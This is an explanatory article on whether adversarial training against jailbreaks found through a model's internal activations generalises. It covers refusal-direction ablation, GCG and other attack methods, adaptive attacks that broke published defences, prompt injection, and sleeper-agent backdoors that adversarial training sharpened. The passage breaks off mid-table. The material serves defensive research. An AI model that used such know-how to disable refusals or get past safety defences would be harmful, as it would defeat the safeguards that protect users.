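# Training language models on attacks found through their internal features: general defence or patch?

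## What does it mean to train a model on attacks found inside it?

Training a language model on attacks found through its internal features is a way to defend it. Researchers examine the numbers the model computes while processing a request, look for a weakness that attackers can use, and retrain the model until it behaves well despite that weakness. The method combines adversarial training, which trains a model to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail, with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks and how it produces their behaviour. Researchers still disagree about whether this retraining makes a model harder to attack in general or is only a patch, which stops known attacks without protecting against different ones.

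### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After this training, it will continue almost any text, including harmful requests. Developers therefore add safety training, which is further training (fine-tuning) that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Safety training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, a side effect called over-refusal. Any account of a defence has to include over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack but is useless.

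A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request despite its safety training. Jailbreaks that share one method, or exploit one internal weakness, form an attack family. Researchers measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer according to a stated grader. The grader may be a person, a list of phrases or a second model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a keyword grader that counts every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer only translates the request back into English. A grader that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is would not count that answer as a success. So success rates from different graders may not measure the same thing.

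### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which change with every text, unlike its weights. The vector for each token, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

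Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of vectors, and the simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Suppose a toy model's residual stream holds only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). The length of this difference, 5, is the distance between the averages. Dividing the difference by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction along which harmful and harmless requests differ. An activation's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful requests score 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 2.2 and 1.8.

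Researchers can also change the activations directly. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (1, 2) gives (4, 6), and from that point on the toy model processes the request exactly as it would the first harmful one. Ablation, which removes one direction from the activations, turns the harmful (4, 6) into (−0.32, 0.24), whose score is zero. In real chat models, subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones yields the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this direction to switch refusals off and on. The toy model also illustrates an internal weakness. If refusal depends on the score alone, a jailbreak only needs to lower the score, without making the request any less harmful.

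A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's answer. In the toy model, a cut-off at a score of 4.5 would work as a probe. A probe can succeed by using information that no later layer uses, so researchers also test whether ablating a direction changes the model's answers. If it does, the direction matters to those answers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not account for everything behind refusal inside the model. A defender who trains against one direction may therefore leave other routes of attack open.

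### A minimum over a maximum

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the correct response. For a chat model, x might be a harmful request and y a refusal. The attacker adds a disturbance δ, chosen from an allowed set S, to the input. The loss L grows as the model's response gets worse, and E is the average over examples of x and y. For each example, the attacker looks for the allowed disturbance that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum). The developer trains the model to find the weights that minimize the average of these losses (the outer minimum).

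If the loss is small for every disturbance in S, no attack in S succeeds on those examples. This guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside S. Suppose the developer trained the toy model against all shifts of length 3 or less, and a jailbreak moves the activation from (4, 6) to (1, 2), a shift of length 5. The jailbreak could still work even if the training succeeded perfectly.

Making S very large doesn't work, because shifts of length 6 would let the attacker move a harmful request onto the exact point where a harmless one sits. The layers above would have to both refuse and answer at that point, which no choice of weights can achieve, so the developer gets either jailbreaks or over-refusal. A real model has thousands of numbers per token and many tokens from which to tell the two requests apart, but the developer still faces this tradeoff.

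A second gap arises inside S, because nobody can normally prove that a search has found the worst disturbance in a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst disturbance with projected gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps towards higher loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. If the search stops at a mild disturbance, the model learns to withstand a weaker attacker than the formula describes.

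### From an internal finding to a retrained model

In practice, researchers find attacks and train the model on them in a loop. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example, which starts from the refusal direction.

1. Find an internal weakness. Researchers compare activations on plain harmful requests with activations on the same requests in jailbreak form, look for a difference that goes with compliance, and test by intervention whether it matters. Yu and colleagues checked whether jailbreaks shift activations against the refusal direction.
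2. Describe the family that uses it. The description concerns what the attacks change inside the model, for instance "lowers the score along the refusal direction at the last token of the request". Wording no longer decides which jailbreaks belong together.
3. Turn the description into training material. Each attacked request gets a refusal as its correct answer. Harmless requests with helpful answers go into the mix to hold over-refusal down.
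4. Retrain. The weights change, and the activations change with them, so a direction computed beforehand goes stale. Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
5. Test again, with the disturbance switched off and real attacks switched on, and with harmless requests alongside. Whatever still gets through is the starting point for another round.

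The third step can be done in two ways. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference by dividing the model into two parts. The lower part, f, turns text into activations, and the upper part, g, turns activations into an answer. Training on attack texts changes the input to f, whereas latent adversarial training leaves the text alone and perturbs the activations, which are the input to g.

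Attack texts are realistic, since someone could actually send them, but Yu and colleagues note that computing a single one can take thousands of model evaluations. The model may also learn to recognise only the surface features of the texts. Activations can instead be disturbed directly with arithmetic. Yu and colleagues describe the same contest between attacker and model as Mądry and colleagues, with a safety score in place of the loss, and let the attacker choose from a set T(x) of changes to the activations, for example all vectors up to a certain length. Their training removes the refusal direction instead of searching this set, on the assumption that this comes close to the worst case. Sheshadri and colleagues do search, with a limit on the length of the change at each layer they disturb.

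One disturbance of this kind can stand in for the many texts that have the same effect inside the model, which is the main reason to hope that training on internal findings generalizes. But some disturbances in the set match no text that anyone could write, and part of the training effort goes to them. The training also offers no assurance about texts that shift the activations further than the limit or along a direction outside the set.

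### Four levels of generalization

Claims that a defence "generalizes" vary widely in strength. In the weakest sense, the retrained model resists new prompts from the same family, which pair an attack method used in training with a new harmful request. If the model fails at this, it has memorised its training examples.

A variant of the family changes the form of the attack but relies on the same weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular formulations, from structural safety, where it avoids harm even when the formulation changes. Resistance to variants is some evidence of structural safety, but only around that one weakness.

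A held-out family is an attack family that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing. Kaur asks evaluators to report the success rate on such families and the gap between known and novel attacks. A patch can do well on new prompts and even on variants, but it fails on held-out families. Whether a family counts as held out depends on how researchers group attacks. Two methods may produce texts that look nothing alike and still push the activations the same way. If a model is trained on one and tested on the other, the test attack belongs to a held-out family when attacks are grouped by method, but is only a variant when they are grouped by internal weakness. A good result on such a test is weak evidence about attacks that work in some other way.

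The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who builds or trains attacks against the defended model itself. An attacker with access to the weights can compute the new model's directions and search again for attacks that the allowed set left out, and one without it can still try attacks, read the refusals and adjust. Fixed collections of attacks, including held-out families, don't test this adaptation because they were assembled before the attacker started work.

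### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

At all four levels the evidence consists of counts, and small counts mislead in both directions. If each try on a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the other tries, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1% and the attacker makes K = 100 tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. After 300 tries it is 95%. Nguyen and colleagues use the formula to show that a reported success rate can rise without the attack improving. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the same warning that repeated sampling raises the success rate of any jailbreak when one success among many samples is enough and the model's answers vary between samples. Retraining that cuts the success rate per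 try from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a success in 100 tries to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries still has a 63% chance.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. If "1%" instead means that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, then repeating a randomly chosen request a hundred times succeeds 1% of the time, not 63%. An adaptive attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts by using earlier attempts to improve later ones. Grading errors also accumulate. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, will report at least one "success" for about 63% of requests after 100 samples each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

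A retrained model that gives no harmful answer in 100 tests could still have a true rate of 3%. A model with that rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in twenty, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is a little under 5%. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives their rule of thumb, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3/n when there are no events in n cases. For 100 tests that is 3%, or 3.6% by a stricter two-sided calculation. At a true rate of 3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

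Even that is too favourable to the defence if the test prompts resemble one another. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, in which a group of m related prompts with correlation ρ inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred prompts in four groups of 25 carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 10%. For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last.

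The same reasoning shows how little a test on a few held-out families can establish. Suppose a defence stops all five families in a test, and assume, generously, that the five were drawn at random from all the families there are. If 45% of families still worked, a draw of five would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Reducing that chance would require testing more families, not more prompts per family.

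## What did earlier adversarial training show about attacks left out of training?

Much of the early evidence on adversarial training comes from image classifiers. Attacks on images are easier to study than attacks on text, because a disturbance is a list of changes to pixel values and the allowed set S is defined exactly. An experimenter can therefore train on one set and test on another without dispute over whether the second was held out.

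### One-step and many-step attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy traced such examples to the way networks add up many weighted inputs. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, and the weights have an average size of m, the output moves by εmn. With 784 pixels, an ε of 0.25 and an average weight of 0.05, that comes to 9.8, although no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out in a single step which way to move each pixel:

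δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack took little enough computation to be rerun throughout training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made an ordinary network misread 89.4% of the images. Adversarial training cut that error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain depended on disturbing the images in the worst-case direction, not just on disturbing them.

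Goodfellow and colleagues also perturbed the hidden layers, a forerunner of latent adversarial training. When activations had no upper bound, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Anyone who trains against activation changes of limited size has to rule out this shortcut.

The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues attacked networks trained this way with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps inside the same set S, and found no resistance when ε was large. The networks had fitted the narrow range of images that a one-step attack produces, so the training failed even against other attacks inside S.

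Training on projected gradient descent worked much better. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the MNIST network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starting points. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 87.3% on unchanged images and 45.8% under attack. Both networks did about as well or better against attacks that used a different loss or came from a separately trained network. Robustness carried over from one search method to another, but all these attacks used the same limit on each pixel.

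### Disturbances of another type

An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks on attacks under each limit and tested every network on all three types. They ran several attacks of each type on 1,000 images and counted an image as correct only if none of them made the network misclassify it. The table gives the percentage correct.

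| Network trained on | Unchanged images | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| The worst of all three for each image | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

Training on ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against the other two types. Training on ℓ1 gave a good deal of protection against ℓ2, and vice versa, but neither helped against ℓ∞. On CIFAR10, by contrast, the network trained on ℓ1 had 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the one trained on ℓ∞ had only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. An ordinary network scored zero on both. Protection against an attack left out of training therefore depended on the training attack, the test attack and the dataset.

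Training on every known type of attack helped only partly. The MNIST network in the last row classified 52.4% of images correctly when the attacker could choose any of the three types for each image. A CIFAR10 network trained on both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one of the two, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

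Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one simple setting no classifier can resist two types of attack at once. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature of the input usually equals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attack can change every weak feature by a tiny amount, which is enough to make them collectively point to the wrong label, and an ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature with one large change. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could therefore be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. Any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%, the same total as for a classifier that always answers +1.

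The proof shows how a defence can succeed against one attack by relying on the features that another attack changes. It doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice, since real data are far richer than the data the proof assumes.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how well robustness carried over to a wider range of attacks. The researchers trained 48 networks against eight attacks, mostly on photographs from 100 classes. For networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2, the six held-out attacks were ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed image file, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and expressed the sum as a percentage of what training on that attack can achieve. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if its developers had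 known the attack in advance.

An ordinary network scored an average of 14.0 against the six held-out attacks. Training on ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 units per pixel increased that average to 42.3. Raising the training limit to 32 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the held-out average to 31.8, a decline that a developer testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would have missed.

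The best network trained on ℓ2 alone averaged 50.7, which closes about 43% of the gap between no defence and advance knowledge of each attack. Its accuracy on unchanged images dropped from 86.7% to 76.8%. Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Robustness partly carried over, even to attacks as unlike the training attack as simulated snow, but more training of the same kind did not extend it. These effect sizes are weak evidence about language models, which differ in inputs and scale. Still, the decline at high training strength is a good reason to test held-out attack families during training, not only at the end.

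### How a defence can pass a test it should fail

An attack can fail because the allowed set contains no harmful change, or because the search can't find one that exists. The MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks is a clear case of the second. It kept 78.1% accuracy when Tramèr and Boneh attacked it with ℓ2 changes found by projected gradient descent. An attack that used only the network's decisions, not its gradients, reduced accuracy to 14.0%.

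They found that training had made several units in the network's first layer output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3, the limit used in training. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ2 attack can push a few of them past 0.3, but the gradient at 0 is also zero, so a search that follows gradients can't find which pixels to change. This problem, called gradient masking, had misled Mądry and colleagues, who tested the same kind of network with gradient-based ℓ2 attacks and concluded that it kept significant resistance to them.

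Gradient masking can also arise when researchers train on several attacks at once, as it did in the network trained on all three types. Kang and colleagues relied on gradient-based attacks too, so their held-out scores may be somewhat too high. The problem is probably smaller for photographs, because on the CIFAR10 network trained on ℓ∞, the gradient-based ℓ1 attacks were much stronger than the gradient-free one.

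The basic case for adaptive testing is that training may have removed the signal that fixed attacks follow without removing the weakness. An adaptive attacker can notice that the gradients are flat and search another way. Image researchers learned this repeatedly. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences.

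### Attacks that a person can describe

The disturbances described so far look like noise or bad weather and reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks with recognizable content. They changed the activations inside an image generator, inserted the resulting picture into a photograph, and searched for changes that made a classifier choose the wrong class. Because the generator had learned to draw realistic images, the successful attacks contained features that people could name.

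One attack, designed to make the classifier mistake bees for flies, was full of coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Searching through internal features had led to a weakness that people could understand well enough to exploit with an ordinary photograph.

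They trained against these attacks on a small scale. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, they made sets of 1,024 images, half of them attacked, and retrained the classifier on them. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, with gains of 60 points for inserted patches and about 32 for the other two types. But they trained on each type separately, reported the gain only for that type, and made the attack images before the retraining, so the experiment provides no evidence about held-out attacks or adaptive attackers. It is a precedent for finding attacks through internal features. However, those features belonged to the generator rather than the classifier under attack, which is an important difference from work on refusal directions.

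### Adversarial training with human attackers

Text has no natural counterpart to a limit on pixel changes, since an attacker can write anything. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, let people write whatever they liked. One language model continued a short story by a sentence, and a second, much smaller model had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers wanted this classifier to miss as few of these as possible.

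They attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier accepted. Then a language model paraphrased these examples. In the third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, based on its gradients, and suggested replacements for them. The highlighting is a simple form of interpretability. The tool as a whole cut the time contractors needed per successful attack on the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13.

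After all three rounds, the contractors needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without, although the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67). Training on the first two kinds of attack had already made the third kind slower, before the classifier had seen any examples of it. The training therefore carried over somewhat to a held-out attack, but a closely related one, since the same sort of contractor was attacking the same task. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with the tool, using different strategies, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of attacks had missed them.

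An ordinary test would not have shown this. With or without adversarial training, each version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a set of 100,033 new story excerpts. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. This did no damage here because the story generator could try again, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use. Today's chat models are much larger networks and face a much wider range of harms, so the doubling in time may not apply to them. The lesson that a training set can only contain the failures its attackers think of seems more likely to apply.

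### Attacks that keep up with the model

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, brought adversarial training to chat models and jailbreaks on a larger scale. HarmBench is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, on which they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No defence held against every attack, and bigger models were no more robust than smaller ones. (For image networks under adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues had found that size mattered a great deal, and their smallest networks learned nothing useful when trained on strong attacks.)

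Producing attack texts takes a lot of computation, so earlier experiments limited how often they did it. Mazeika and colleagues describe one that trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts and another that produced new attacks four times during training. Their own method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of attack texts and improves them against the model as its weights change. It improves them with GCG, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to search for text that draws out a harmful answer. R2D2 is thus the closest counterpart in text to training on attacks found by projected gradient descent.

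HarmBench reports that R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other defence at the time and made the model more robust to a wide range of other attacks. Because R2D2 trains on GCG, the first result shows generalization only in the weakest sense. Comparing R2D2 with newer methods that train on activations makes it clearer how well it protects against the other attacks.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as useful for developing attacks and defences together under controlled conditions. To guard against training to the test, the benchmark sets aside 410 of its 510 behaviours, and neither attackers nor defenders may tune on them. But this split holds out harmful requests, not attack methods, so on its own it can't show that a defence protects against a family of attacks left out of training.

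### A trigger that training sharpened

Adversarial training can also make a weakness harder to detect without removing it. In the 2024 sleeper agents study, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, then switch to harmful behaviour. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could persist through ordinary fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes even made the models better at recognizing their trigger.

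This can happen because training penalizes harmful behaviour only on the inputs that the attacker finds. If the attacker never finds the trigger, the model can reduce the penalty either by losing the behaviour or by confining it more strictly to the trigger. Both outcomes look the same on every training input, and in both the model appears safer than before in any test without the trigger. Latent adversarial training is partly a response to this problem, because changing the activations might set off the hidden behaviour even if nobody knows the trigger.

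Because the researchers planted these triggers themselves, the study shows what adversarial training can do but not how often it happens. Jailbreaks generally exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Still, a model trained on a few attack families can lower its loss in the same two ways, by refusing harmful requests in any form or by learning to spot those families.

### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

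Nasr and colleagues tested the lessons from image classifiers on twelve published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model works on, such as an email, that make it act against its user's wishes. The researchers searched for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

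Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against the new attacks most of them had rates above 90%. Three of the twelve worked by fine-tuning the language model itself on attack examples, and not a separate detector:

- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of attempts on HarmBench.
- MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injections, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of the adaptive ones.
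- StruQ, also for prompt injections, failed in every case tested.

Human attackers were still the hardest to stop. On a selected group of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. A defence that doubles the attacker's work, as in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, could still show a 100% attack success rate in these tests. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. But the results are enough to reject the near-zero figures as estimates of a determined attacker's success. They also make fixed tests weak evidence for any newer defence.

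Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attacks. In their view, only optimizing the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the loop searches. One of their own cases shows how such a defence can fail against other kinds. Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections, was trained through a contest between attacker and defender. Its developers reported almost no misses, even against GCG, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time.

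## Do different jailbreaks exploit the same internal weakness?

Nasr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it searches for. How much this limits a defence depends on how many different internal weaknesses jailbreaks exploit. If all jailbreaks change the same few activations, training against that change could weaken them all, including those nobody has written yet. If each family of jailbreaks exploits a different weakness, developers must find and train against each one in turn.

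Attack success rates can't show whether different jailbreaks exploit the same internal weakness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 30 attacks on ten models, using the same grader throughout. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. Different attacks may have exposed different weaknesses, as *Jailbreak Foundry* argues, but all 30 could also have exploited the same weakness with varying effectiveness. Researchers have to examine the models' activations to tell these explanations apart.

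### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at each combination of layer and formatting token after the request. They chose the candidate that best turned refusal off when ablated and on when added, with little other effect on the model.

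Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token made them answer many of these requests. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga. The researchers also removed the direction permanently and retested the largest model in each family. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

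Refusal in these models therefore passes through a narrow bottleneck. Someone who writes a jailbreak can change the activations only through the text, so jailbreaks don't necessarily exploit this bottleneck. Arditi and colleagues examined one text attack in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, appending a meaningless string of characters (an adversarial suffix) to 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high.

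Eight attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for part of the drop. These heads normally attend to the harmful request and add strongly to the refusal direction, but the suffix drew their attention to itself. The experiment shows that text can exploit the bottleneck, but it tested only one suffix on one model, so it can't establish how many jailbreaks work this way.

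### Four attacks that lower the same score

Yu and colleagues tested four attack methods on three models, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The methods were GCG, two other automated searches called PAIR and AutoDAN, and a fixed collection of jailbreaks written by people. For each method, the researchers kept only the successful jailbreaks and averaged the shift from the activations of the plain request to those of its jailbreak version. They then compared this average shift with the reversed refusal direction by cosine similarity:

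cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the toy model from the first section, the jailbreak that moves the activation from (4, 6) to (1, 2) produces the shift (−3, −4), which is exactly opposite to the refusal direction, so its similarity to the reversed refusal direction is 1. Two random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a moderate similarity is unlikely to be due to chance. All four attacks produced shifts that matched the reversed refusal direction far better than chance in every layer except the earliest.

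The researchers then reran the successful jailbreaks, but reset the score along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests and left all other directions unchanged. This effectively disabled all four attacks without making the model's answers worse. Resetting the score would have made almost no difference to an attack that hadn't changed it, so this is good evidence that these attacks depend on lowering the score.

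The fact that resetting the score stops these jailbreaks doesn't show that they work only by lowering it. A jailbreak might need both a low score and some other change, and resetting the score would still stop it. Analysing only successful jailbreaks also can't show why other attempts by the same method fail. Yu and colleagues nevertheless considered the mechanism general enough to build a training method on it.

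### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models, and selected the 12 to 14 most effective types for each model. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak.

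All the vectors within a model pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. A simple way to interpret this is to treat each vector as the sum of a part common to all jailbreak types and a part specific to its own type, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. A similarity of 0.5 then means that the common part accounts for half of each vector's squared length.

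To test whether the common part matters, the researchers subtracted each vector from the activations during successful jailbreaks. They tested each vector on 20 jailbreaks of every selected type, so most were of a different type from the one used to compute the vector. Between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, and some of the jailbreaks counted as stopped had produced garbled answers, not refusals. Even the vector computed from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tested it.

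If a jailbreak vector points partly against the refusal direction, subtracting it adds refusal, which could also explain these results. Arditi and colleagues found that enough added refusal makes a model reject even harmless requests. So the vectors may stop jailbreaks in the same way without sharing everything that makes jailbreaks work. However, when Ball and colleagues added the vectors to plain harmful requests, success rates ranged from 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. This suggests that the vectors contain a good part of what makes the jailbreaks succeed.

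The researchers then asked whether this common part was a loss of perceived harmfulness. They computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction and measured how similar each jailbreak's activations were to it. Most of the successful jailbreaks reduced the similarity, though much less in one of the four models. But larger reductions didn't consistently go with higher success rates, so some other change must help determine which jailbreaks succeed. Two of the types that reduced the similarity most were not among the most successful, while a type that succeeded on 97% of requests in one model reduced it comparatively little.

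*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of newer attack methods, also supports a shared mechanism. It found that, across seven methods and five models, jailbreaks shift activations towards the region of safe requests, weaken the components that promote refusal and strengthen those that promote agreement.

### Predicting success for an unfamiliar method

The main evidence against a shared weakness comes from a comparison of successful and failed jailbreaks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) compiled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open models and graded the answers with HarmBench's classifier. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model.

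The researchers trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the training and test sets included the same jailbreak methods, the probes reached over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

For the harder test, Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. Only a few exceeded 80%. Probes that could represent curved boundaries between success and failure had the same difficulty as linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods succeed through different features of the prompt.

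A probe could also fail this test because some methods work much more often than others. It can do well on familiar methods by recognizing each one and learning its usual success rate, but that doesn't help with a new method, even one that exploits the same weakness. The drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it first appears.

The probes found features that affect the models' behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the models' activations during 100 plain harmful requests, with settings chosen to preserve scores on a general knowledge test. Pushing the activations in the direction the probes associated with successful attacks nearly doubled the attack success rate. Pushing them the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety training on the same data. Because these requests contained no jailbreak, the effect suggests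 that at least some of the features are not tied to one attack method. The researchers also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

### How both findings can be true

Yu et al. and Ball et al. compared jailbreaks with the same requests in plain form, which shows what a jailbreak changes. Kirch et al. instead compared successful attempts with failed ones to show what decides the outcome. If every attempt lowered the refusal score by the same amount, the first comparison would find a strong common effect, but the score wouldn't help predict which attempts succeed.

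In a second toy model, the activations have three numbers: the refusal score r and two other features, a and b. The model refuses whenever r − a − b is greater than 4. A plain harmful request produces (7, 0, 0), so the model refuses it. Every jailbreak in family A lowers r to 5, and half of them also raise a to 2. Family B does the same with b in place of a.

| Request | Activation (r, a, b) | r − a − b | Result |
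|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (7, 0, 0) | 7 | Refusal |
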